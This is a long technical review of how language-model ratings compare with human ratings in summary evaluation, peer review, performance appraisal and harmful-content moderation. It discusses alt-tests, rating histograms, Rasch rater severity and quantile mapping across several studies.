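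Passing the test lets researchers use the model's labels instead of recruiting another annotator of the same kind for the same task. To pass, the model must be about as close to the group, item by item, as a member of the group is. Unlike a correlation, this criterion can be affected by a constant shift or a compressed scale, since either can increase the distances. However, it does not require the model's histogram to match the group's.

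Without examples, no model passed on SummEval as a whole, but several passed on single criteria:

| Criterion and model | 5s from experts | 5s from model | Pearson correlation | Annotators beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, GPT-4o | 25% | 0% | 0.47 | 3 of 3 |
| Coherence, GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 0% | 0.42 | 3 of 3 |
| Consistency, Mistral 7B | 89% | 97% | 0.10 | 3 of 3 |
| Consistency, GPT-4o | 89% | 34% | 0.62 | 0 of 3 |

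Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than Mistral Large, passed on consistency although its ratings hardly tracked the experts'. Calderon and colleagues admit that always answering 5 would pass too. The experts' majority rating is 5 for 89% of the summaries, and on those the constant answer ties with or beats the person set aside. That person can be closer on at most the other 11%, within the 20% margin. GPT-4o was far better at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, but it failed because it usually gave a 4 where the experts gave a 5.

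They propose to fix this by weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority rating, so that each rating value counts equally. The experts' majority ratings for consistency are almost all 1, 2, 3 or 5, so the summaries rated 5 would make up about a quarter of the total weight instead of 89%, and a model that always answers 5 would fail. The fix would do little about GPT-4o's coherence ratings, because 5s already make up a quarter of the experts' ratings there, and equal weighting would only lower their share to about a fifth.

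GPT-4o could pass without ever giving a 5 partly because of how the test defines closeness. Calderon and colleagues prove that for numerical ratings the ideal model gives the mean of the annotators' ratings, which is never further from the remaining annotators' ratings than the excluded annotator's is. Means vary less than individual ratings, so some variance compression is ideal under this test. That suits researchers who want one good rating per item, but not those who want to know how many summaries people would rate 5.

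*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel stays close to that of the human panel. By default, the disagreement (one minus alpha) may grow by at most a tenth. It doesn't require the same people to have rated every item, so it could be used on 11 datasets that the older version could not handle.

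Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so a model that always gives the same rating is less likely to pass. Suppose three experts agree on every summary, with 89% rated 5 and the rest rated 1. Replacing one expert with a constant 5 lowers alpha from 1 to 0.46. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and 35% of the model-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. They designed the test to assess what annotators have in common, not how they differ, so the ratings of a model that passes may still reveal nothing about how widely people's ratings vary.

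### Two panels, one judge

In all of these results, "the humans" are the three experts. Fabbri and colleagues also had five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rate each SummEval summary, using the same instructions. The average expert and crowd ratings had a correlation close to zero, so the researchers used only the expert ratings to evaluate automatic metrics.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, November 2026) compared ratings from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with those of both panels. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. A better judge would not have closed the gap, since the experts' own average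 ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model did.

One crowd worker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd ratings were not random. Correcting for noise among annotators would not have revealed a problem with either panel. But the program that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, and for only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, against 6% expected by chance.

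Narayanan does not identify the cause, but notes that the panels also followed different procedures, since only the experts had a second round. It is strange that five people would agree on which summaries of an article are better when their choices are unrelated to which program wrote them. The same figures would appear if the released data had matched the crowd ratings to the right articles but the wrong summaries. Agreement within the panel could not reveal this error, because all five ratings would have moved together.

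Whatever the cause, the same model would look well validated or useless depending on which panel a researcher chose. Few other datasets allow this check. Of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval supported the whole analysis item by item. DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, also has identifiable panels that rated every item. But one model wrote all its responses, so researchers cannot use its ratings to test whether a panel can tell better systems from worse ones.

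## Peer review and performance ratings: skewed and two-peaked scores

Ratings help decide which papers a conference accepts and which employees a company promotes. People use these scales unevenly too. Reviewers seldom give the best or worst scores, and managers almost never give the worst ones. A model's ratings may cluster because human ratings do, so a comparison needs to check whether both cluster at the same scores.

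### Ratings of conference papers

ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, publish many of their reviews online. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers from the 2021 to 2025 conferences, half accepted and half rejected, and compared the results with 3,910 human reviews. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5-9B are general models. The fifth, OpenReviewer, is a small model fine-tuned on real reviews.

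The table shows the percentage of ratings at each score when the prompt included the conference's own rating labels. The last three rows are calculated from these percentages.

| Score | Human | DeepSeek | Gemma | GPT-5 | OpenReviewer | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
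| 4 | 10.9 | 1.3 | 9.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 23.8 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 19.6 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 36.7 | 31.6 | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 33.2 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 19.3 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 58.6 | 19.1 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 43.6 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| SD | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Total variation distance from human | – | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

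Human reviewers gave a 5 or 6 just over half the time, and a 1, 2, 9 or 10 less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's ratings peak at 8, with a smaller peak at 2, and only 9% of them are from 3 to 5. Their SD is larger than that of the human ratings, so checking for variance compression would not have revealed the mismatch. Qwen's ratings have almost the same SD as the human ratings but are 1.4 points higher on average. Only Gemma's ratings are clearly compressed.

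OpenReviewer came closest to the human histogram, and GPT-5 was the closest of the general models. OpenReviewer's distance was 0.05, not much more than the average of about 0.03 that chance alone would produce between two random samples of these sizes from the same histogram.

But the model with the histogram closest to the reviewers' did not agree best with them. Żurawicki and colleagues added each model to the human panel as an extra reviewer and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for each conference and year. Alpha was low among the human reviewers alone, at 0.32 to 0.37 for ICLR and 0.18 to 0.26 for NeurIPS. Adding GPT-5 raised it in eight of the ten cases, and adding OpenReviewer raised it in three. Adding DeepSeek lowered it in all ten, by 0.10 to 0.25.

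OpenReviewer lowered alpha most in 2025 at both conferences. This could be because the model had seen some of the older reviews in training, but the drops were small (about 0.05) and NeurIPS also introduced a new scale that year. Żurawicki and colleagues compared the content of reviews only for 2025 papers to reduce the risk that the model had seen the reviews in training, but their comparison of ratings uses all five years.

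### Which scores reviewers could choose

The conferences' scoring scales changed over the years, so not every reviewer could choose from all ten scores in the table. ICLR 2025 reviewers could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and NeurIPS 2025 reviewers could give whole numbers from 1 to 6. The available scores may partly explain why human reviewers gave 3 more often than 4.

The same score can also mean different things at different conferences. A 5 meant "marginally below the acceptance threshold" at ICLR 2025 but "accept" at NeurIPS 2025, where 6 was the highest possible score. The pooled histogram counts scores from both scales together. Alpha avoids this problem because Żurawicki and colleagues calculated it separately for each conference and year.

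The longer prompt gave the models the same list of possible scores as the reviewers, so some of GPT-5's and OpenReviewer's success may come from following that list. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's two peaks appeared at the same conference. ICLR 2025 did not allow a score of 2, so the low peak must come from other conferences or years unless DeepSeek ignored its instructions.

Żurawicki and colleagues also used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 1 to 10 for every conference. DeepSeek then gave 93% of the papers an 8, and Qwen gave 88% an 8 or 9. In one example review, DeepSeek rated a paper 8 with the short prompt and 5 with the NeurIPS 2025 prompt. Both scores mean that the paper should be accepted, although the 5 looks much harsher.

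GPT-5's ratings under the two prompts had an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS. For the other models, alpha was close to zero or negative. Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that these models' scores depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the paper. But alpha also falls when one prompt leads to consistently higher scores or uses a different scale, so a model could rank the papers similarly with both prompts and still have a low alpha.

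Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and the models' answers were even more uniform on this question. Human reviewers chose 4 for 46% of their reviews and 3 or lower for 42%. With the longer prompt, DeepSeek chose 4 for 99% of its reviews, so its answers would be almost useless to a conference that weighted reviews by confidence.

### High averages and little spread

A different kind of test produced a much narrower spread of ratings. *GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that advises researchers on their ideas and tests it on papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Four language models read summaries of each paper and of related work, then wrote comments. A small classifier used each model's comments, along with the paper's abstract and claimed contributions, to assign a rating from 1 to 10.

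| Rater | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.46 |
| GUIDE-7B | 5.81 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.19 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 0.10 |

Liu and colleagues trained GUIDE-7B, a small model, partly by rewarding comments that led to ratings similar to human ones. This brought its average rating closer to the human average, but the variance of its ratings is still less than a sixth of the human variance.

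The human variance was probably calculated from each paper's average rating, since the study's examples include human ratings of 3.5 and 7.5, which no single reviewer could have given. Individual reviewers' ratings would therefore have varied even more.

The classifier may have caused much of the compression by predicting scores near the middle when it was uncertain. If it did this just enough to minimise squared error, the variances in the table would imply correlations of only 0.26 to 0.42 with the human ratings. The systems' ratings still contained some information about quality. Of the 30% of papers each system rated highest, 48% to 51% had been accepted, compared with 32% of all papers.

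### What skewness and kurtosis say about telling papers apart

Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, measured the shape of model scores directly. Google's Gemini Pro (versions 1.0 and 1.5) read the introductions and conclusions of 246 articles from three leading information systems journals and rated their quality from 1 to 10. The scores had a mean of 8.3 and an SD of 0.50, and ranged from 6.0 to 9.6. Their skewness was −1.08 and their kurtosis was 3.57. (The study reports 0.57, because it subtracts the normal distribution's value of 3.)

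The scores have a longer tail on the low side, and a few articles lie unusually far from the mean relative to the SD. The lowest score is 4.6 SDs below the mean, but that is only 2.3 points. The bimodality coefficient of 0.61 exceeds the benchmark for two peaks, but only because the scores are skewed, as with Model C in the ten-item example.

Neither statistic shows how well Gemini could tell articles apart, because both use standardised scores and would be the same if every score were three times as far from the mean. The small SD is more informative. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds would lie between 7.8 and 8.8. But this narrow spread could be correct, because all the articles had passed peer review at top journals, and the study has no human scores to compare with.

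Li, Qin and Sheng argue that the narrow range prevents Gemini from detecting small differences in quality. They assume that it squeezes true scores evenly into a narrower range and reports them in steps of 0.1. The smallest true difference that it can detect is then:

smallest detectable difference = 0.1 × (true mean − true minimum) / (model mean − model minimum)

If the true scores had a mean of 9 and a minimum of 5, the widest gap the study considers, the formula would give 0.1 × 4 / 2.3, or about 0.17 points. That is small on a ten-point scale, so squeezing alone would do little harm. The formula leaves out random error, which is a bigger problem when the scores are so close together.

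The same study has stronger evidence of such error. When Gemini chose the better of two articles, its choice sometimes changed if the articles appeared in the opposite order. From these inconsistencies, the researchers estimate that 22% to 41% of its choices were wrong, depending on the type of article, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Chief executives and job applicants

Managers are known to rate employees leniently and to cluster their ratings in the middle of the scale. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5-mini does the same. They gave it the names and companies of the chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and asked it to rate each executive's performance in 2024.

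One prompt used common labels, from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"). The other, a target-distribution prompt, told the model to give a 5 to executives in the best fifth of the S&P 500, a 4 to those in the next fifth, and so on. The last column shows the ratings of 2,540 US managers at a multinational company, which the study includes for comparison.

| Rating | GPT-5-mini, common labels | GPT-5-mini, target distribution | Managers at a multinational |
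|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 13.5% | 1.7% |

With common labels, the total variation distance between GPT-5-mini's histogram and the company's is less than 0.05. But at another firm in the study, where half of the ratings were 4s and a third were 5s, the distance is 0.44. The ratings are also of different people, and most of these executives may have met expectations, so similar histograms do not show that the model is as lenient as a human rater would be.

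The target distribution provides a clearer test, since by definition a fifth of the executives belong in each group. GPT-5-mini put only 0.2% of them in the bottom group. Uncertainty could explain the many 3s, but not why ratings above 3 were 13 times as common as ratings below 3. When the model rated five executives in one prompt, it still put only 0.8% in the bottom group, about four people instead of 100. The ratings became more varied, but their average rose from 3.57 to 3.68, further from the target of 3. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model rarely gives low ratings because it learned from public writing about leaders, which tends to be positive.

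The same prompt worked much better for job applications. GPT-5-mini wrote 200-word applications for three entry-level jobs, each at a randomly chosen quality level from 1 to 5. A separate run of the model, without access to the intended levels, then rated the applications. When each prompt included the target distribution and five applications, the model gave each rating to about 20% of applications overall.

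However, matching the target did not make the ratings more accurate. The table shows the average gap between an application's rating and its intended quality.

| Prompt | One application at a time | Five at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Common labels | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Target distribution | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Rating five applications together reduced the error with both prompts, probably because the model could compare them. Across all group sizes, the target distribution made a difference of 0.013 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the same model wrote and rated the applications.

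In a third test, Rilke and Sliwka used data from an experiment in which workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. The rater saw a worker's result on one of ten pages, along with the mean and SD for all 780 workers. When GPT-5-mini was given the target distribution, its leniency and clustering disappeared, even though it rated one worker at a time. The mean and SD let it work out where a result stood relative to the others, which it couldn't do for the executives.

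GPT-5-mini then estimated each worker's overall score, from 0 to 100, after seeing one page of their work. Its estimates were about 20 plus 0.525 times the percentage correct on that page, so even a perfect page would get only about 73. This narrow range is appropriate because one page is weak evidence. The estimates were close to the best possible ones and more accurate than those of human supervisors. The supervisors rated workers about ten points higher when the rating determined a bonus, while GPT-5-mini's estimates were unaffected.

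### Forcing the histogram to match

Researchers can also adjust a model's scores after it has rated the items. Żurawicki and colleagues say that DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen would need score normalisation or distribution matching before their ratings could replace human ones. A common method is quantile mapping, which ranks the items by the model's scores and then gives each score to the same share of items as people did. If people gave the lowest score to 20% of items, the model's lowest 20% also receive it, and so on up the scale.

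Suppose people rated ten papers 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. A model gave a 7 to one of the papers rated 3, a 9 to one of the papers rated 8, and an 8 to the other eight papers. Quantile mapping turns the 7 into a 3 and the 9 into an 8. It has to assign the remaining ratings (one 3, three 5s, three 6s and one 8) to the eight tied papers at random, because the model gave them all the same score. The mapped scores match the human histogram exactly, but most of the differences between the papers are arbitrary.

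The table shows the mean squared error for this and some simpler corrections.

| Correction | Mean squared error | Histogram matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.10 | no |
| Quantile mapping, ties split at random | 2.80 on average | yes |
| Human average of 5.5 for every paper | 2.65 | no |
| Model score minus 2.5 | 1.85 | no |
| Quantile mapping, tied papers all get 5.5 | 1.40 | no |

Quantile mapping greatly reduces the error, but only because it removes the model's leniency. Subtracting 2.5 from every score also removes the leniency and leaves a smaller error. When ties are broken at random, quantile mapping has a slightly larger error than giving every paper the average human score.

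This follows because, once the model's ratings have the same mean and SD as the human ratings, their mean squared error is twice the human variance times (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two. Giving everyone the human average produces an error equal to the human variance. Forcing the model's ratings to have the full human spread therefore has a lower error than the constant answer only if r is above 0.5. In the example, r averages 0.47.

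DeepSeek produced ties this severe with the short prompt, giving 93% of the papers an 8. To match PRAIB's human histogram, a mapping would have to spread those papers across every rating from 3 to 8 without any information about which were better. Breaking the ties properly takes new information, such as from probability-weighted scores or from rating several items together, as with the job applications.

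Accepting a fixed share of papers is a simple version of the same correction. The review component of AI Scientist, an automated research system, accepted 17%, 69% or 85% of the ICLR 2025 papers, depending on the language model. Liu and colleagues fixed the rate by accepting the 30% that GUIDE-7B rated highest, and 69.1% of the resulting accept-or-reject decisions were correct. But rejecting every paper would have been correct 68.1% of the time. Accepting a random 30% would have been correct about 57% of the time, so GUIDE-7B's ranking helped, but part of that accuracy came from accepting about the right share of papers.

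Quantile mapping also assumes that new items are as good as the reference items, which supplied the human shares. If people would rate every paper in the next batch 6 or 8, the mapping in the example would still give half of them a 3 or a 5. PRAIB's human histogram comes from a sample in which half of the papers were accepted, so mapping to it would produce scores that are too high for ordinary ICLR submissions, about a third of which are accepted. Using the same histogram for the 246 published journal articles would give half of them a 5 or lower.

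An alternative is to work out the cutoffs once on the reference set and keep them fixed, so that, for example, every paper with a model score of 9 becomes an 8. A stronger batch can then receive higher ratings. But this works only if the model keeps using its scale the same way. DeepSeek gave an 8 to 59% of the papers with one prompt and 93% of the same papers with the other, so with fixed cutoffs, changing the prompt would have looked like an improvement in the research.

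## Harmful content: how strictly people and models rate

Content moderation also uses cutoffs. A company removes a comment or blocks a chatbot's reply when its harm rating passes a certain point. How much the company removes or blocks therefore depends on how strictly the rater uses the scale, as well as on whether the rater can tell more harmful content from less harmful content.

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate the same potentially harmful material. 23 language models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and the researchers looked for other traits that the models attached to it unusually often. They found 1,580 such associations, for example between farm work and illiteracy. In the United Kingdom, 247 people each rated 50 associations on whether they reinforce a harmful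 stereotype, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), so each association received about eight human ratings. Each of the 23 models rated every association three times, with the same instructions.

### Fewer top ratings, wider averages

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 1 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Ratings of 5 | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| SD of the associations' average ratings | 0.59 | 0.76 |
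| Average SD among raters of one association | 1.00 | 0.61 |

In the pooled histograms, the models seem to use a slightly narrower scale than people, since they gave 5 a third as often and mostly chose 4 instead. But the average ratings of the associations vary more for models than for people. This can happen because the models agree more with one another, so averaging narrows the spread of their ratings less.

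The item averages have an SD of 0.59 for people and 0.76 for models, but the real gap is larger because the human averages are noisier. With an SD of 1.00 among raters, an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.36, which adds to the spread of the human averages. Removing this noise leaves an SD of at most 0.47 for people, compared with 0.75 for the models, whose averages rest on many more ratings. With so few raters per item, some of the highest human averages are probably due to chance. For example, linking city life with childlessness has the fifth-highest average on the list of harmful associations, at 4.29, well above linking Jewish people with finance, at 3.86.

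By the same rough calculation, differences between associations account for about a fifth of the variance in human ratings, and differences between people rating the same association account for the rest. For the models, differences between associations account for about three fifths. The simulated survey respondents similarly differed a lot between profiles and little within them.

The average model ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.64. The human averages are noisy, so even a perfect predictor of a much larger panel's average ratings could not exceed about 0.8. Overall, models rated associations 0.11 points lower than people did. They rated stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration status lower, but rated stereotypes about gender higher.

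Google's models gave low ratings on nearly every topic, while several of OpenAI's gave ratings close to or slightly above the human ones. When Le Jeune and colleagues subtracted each model's own average, a simple way to remove a rater's strictness, most of the differences between companies disappeared and the differences between topics remained.

### Rasch measurement

Rasch measurement, which comes from educational and psychological testing, removes the effect of raters' strictness more carefully. It treats each rating as the combined result of the thing rated, the question asked and the rater, and estimates a separate number for each. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied it to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. Each rater answered ten questions per comment, from whether its sentiment is negative to whether it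 calls for mass killing.

The model compares the probability of each answer with that of the answer just below it, for example "strongly agree" with "agree":

log(probability of answer k / probability of answer k − 1) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for answer k

A question is difficult if raters agree with it only when a comment is very hateful, as with the question about mass killing. When two raters answer the same question about the same comment, every term except severity is the same for both, so the difference between their log-odds is the difference between their severities, whatever the comment. The method can therefore compare raters who saw different comments, provided that the ratings fit the model.

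A rater with high severity tends to give low scores, as a severe examiner gives low marks. In this study a high score means more hateful, so a rater with high severity applies fewer hateful labels. A moderator who flags a lot, whom most people would call strict, therefore has low severity, like the lenient managers who give everyone high ratings.

### Where the models fall on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used only human ratings to estimate how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was. They then held those values fixed and estimated the severity of nine models from the models' answers about 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations.

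All nine models had lower severity than the median person, so they applied hateful labels more readily. Their severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta. The difference of 1.09 means that, for any comment, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

Across a larger set of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general capability index. More capable models tended to apply the hateful label less often, which brought them closer to people. But capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in severity, and models from the same company often differed widely. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models or better judgment could explain the trend, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

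### The same ranking, different removals

The invented example below shows how a difference in severity affects moderation. A site has 100 comments, most of them mild, and asks whether each one is hateful, yes or no. The question has a difficulty of 0. The table gives the Rasch probability that raters with the severities of GPT-5.4 and Llama would answer yes.

| Number of comments | Hatefulness | Yes, at severity −0.18 | Yes, at severity −1.27 |
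|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.5 | 9% | 23% |
| 25 | −1.5 | 21% | 44% |
| 15 | −0.5 | 42% | 68% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 66% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 84% | 94% |

Both raters put the comments in the same order, so Spearman's correlation between their probabilities is 1. If the site removes every comment with a probability above 50%, it removes 10 comments using the first rater's probabilities and 25 using the second's.

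Raising the second rater's cutoff to 75% would exactly undo the difference. As with the conference papers, a site could find that cutoff from a sample that people have also rated, but the correction works only if the rater is equally strict on every kind of comment and every question.

### Departures from a constant shift

The models' strictness varied by question. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each model's answers to each question differed from what its overall severity predicted, and found significant differences in 30 of the 90 model-question pairs. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than predicted, but they were generally less ready than predicted to agree that a comment dehumanised people, called for violence or called for mass killing.

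The models seem to rate differently from people because they read the extreme questions literally and the general label broadly. One of the comments with the largest disagreements used profanity while telling an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only two of the nine models rated it dehumanising. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only one model agreed that it called for mass killing. The literal reading isn't obviously worse, because the mass-killing question asks about the deliberate killing of a large group.

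Strictness also varied with the group that a comment targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall strictness predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A site that used a single corrected cutoff would still remove too many comments about one group and too few about another.

Most models also applied fewer hateful labels when the prompt reversed the order of the questions, starting with mass killing and ending with the milder ones. The change was significant for the four least capable of the nine models. Reversing the order cut the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by 24% for MiniMax M2.5 and 46% for GPT-OSS 120B. Asking one question at a time mostly changed severity little, but MiniMax's fell from −0.40 to −1.03, a larger shift than any from reversing the order. Severity estimates therefore depend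 on the prompt as well as the model.

Agreement figures would not have revealed these problems. The models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions. Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' answers alone, and it ranked 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92.

### The case against copying human spread

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, but much of the spread in those ratings could be error. If people disagree because they are tired, rushed or confused about the rules, a model that matched their distribution of ratings would reproduce their mistakes, and the models' closer agreement would be an advantage.

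The best evidence for this view comes from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026). Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco AI Defense, which labels conversations to build and test safety filters. Definitions of categories such as harassment are usually a sentence or two long, and raters fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Berlin and Swanda instead wrote documents that list required elements, decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. Their harassment document is over 300 lines long.

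Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used these documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows how often the members of each trio disagreed about whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm.

| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
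| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda then examined all 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed, and found two recurring human mistakes. People often chose only one category when several applied, for instance marking a conversation as financial harm but not as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules. Berlin and Swanda argue that the rules are too long for people to keep in mind while labelling, whereas a model rereads them in full each time.

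Detailed definitions also made models more consistent with one another. On real ChatGPT conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition and 0.4 with the full document. Some apparent differences in strictness between raters may therefore come from an incomplete definition.

The evidence is strong for non-violent crime, where the people disagreed on about 118 conversations and the models on about 33. The difference is only about two conversations for harassment and about four for hate speech. The comparison also favours the models in two ways. Berlin and Swanda had tuned the documents to produce agreement among models, using other data to find cases where models disagreed and adding rules to settle them. The models also judged each category separately, which rules out the mistake of choosing only one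 category, and people might avoid that mistake too if they judged one category at a time.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are accurate. Language models share much of their training data, and *StereoTales* found that models from different companies had the same blind spots. Even with the full documents, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations. Most of the cases Berlin and Swanda checked were ambiguous, with each model relying on a different rule from the same document. A person could settle them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

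### Separating error from difference of view

Most safety ratings depend partly on written rules and partly on raters' own judgment of what is harmful. If a rule determines the answer, a person or model that departs from it has made an error, but on a question of judgment, a minority answer may be a sincere opinion.

The DICES safety ratings allow a closer look because many people rated each conversation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Some of the spread in the ratings was clearly error, and the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

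The boundary is not sharp, however. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) reanalysed the same data and removed only 11 raters, whose labels rarely matched the majority's. So at least eight people whose ratings one team discarded as careless remained in the other team's data.

Movva and colleagues then split the remaining 112 people into random halves. The halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, so the panel average was very stable. The median person's labels correlated with the panel average at only 0.51, and the average of three people's labels at 0.72.

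These three figures are consistent with each other. If the raters were interchangeable, a correlation of 0.95 between halves would imply about 0.50 for one person, 0.71 for three, and only 0.25 between any two people. About a quarter of the variance in a person's labels is therefore shared with the others, and the rest is individual. The individual part contains both slips and personal opinions, which the data cannot separate because each person rated each conversation only once. Asking the same people again later would help, since careless answers tend to change more than real opinions.

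GPT-4's labels correlated with the panel average at 0.59, better than the median person's, but the remaining disagreements followed patterns in the content. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given advice on a sensitive matter. In one, a user admitted to an affair and the chatbot recommended honest communication. GPT-4 rated the reply completely safe, but 77% of people rated it unsafe. Only GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations unsafe, and in 15 of them the chatbot had expressed a stereotype or failed to object to a hateful remark. Careless raters cannot explain these gaps, because the panel average is so stable.

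Experts and the public also differed systematically. Aroyo and colleagues found that the labels of trust-and-safety specialists, who write and oversee the rules, differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The specialists chose unsafe and the crowd safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%, which suggests that the specialists were stricter. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, a comparison of the two sets of labels, found that the disagreements were related to the content and structure of the conversations and to the reasons that raters gave. It recommends using the crowd's disagreement as information instead of treating the expert labels as the truth.

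Demographic differences explain only part of the variation between individual raters. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which white men were more likely than others to rate these conversations safe. But agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much among people of the same race and gender as it did across the whole panel. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers had almost no correlation with the actual ratings.

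## Sentence inference with 100 human labels per item

Most datasets have too few raters per item to show how opinion divides on it. An exception is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They collected 100 new labels from crowd workers for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, where raters decide whether a statement follows from its context, contradicts it or does neither. ChaosNLI also covers 1,532 items from αNLI, where people choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

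The SNLI and MNLI pairs are not typical, because Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The most common new label differed from the original majority label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

### One pooled histogram, two sets of labels

The table paraphrases three real sentence pairs. The last column shows an invented labeller that also gives 100 labels per pair. Each cell lists the label counts in the order follows / open / contradicts.

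| Context → statement | Original five | 100 people | Invented labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise → the person is falling to safety | 3 / 2 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| A woman on a bench wears headphones → she is listening to music | 3 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 93 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking two pistols → he saw Adrin preparing to fire | 2 / 3 / 0 | 94 / 5 / 1 | 51 / 48 / 1 |
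| All three pairs together | 8 / 7 / 0 | 151 / 148 / 1 | 151 / 148 / 1 |

The two pooled histograms are identical, although the invented labeller gives nearly the same mix of answers whatever the sentences mean. The total variation distance is 0 for the parachute pair but 0.43 for the headphones and pistols pairs.

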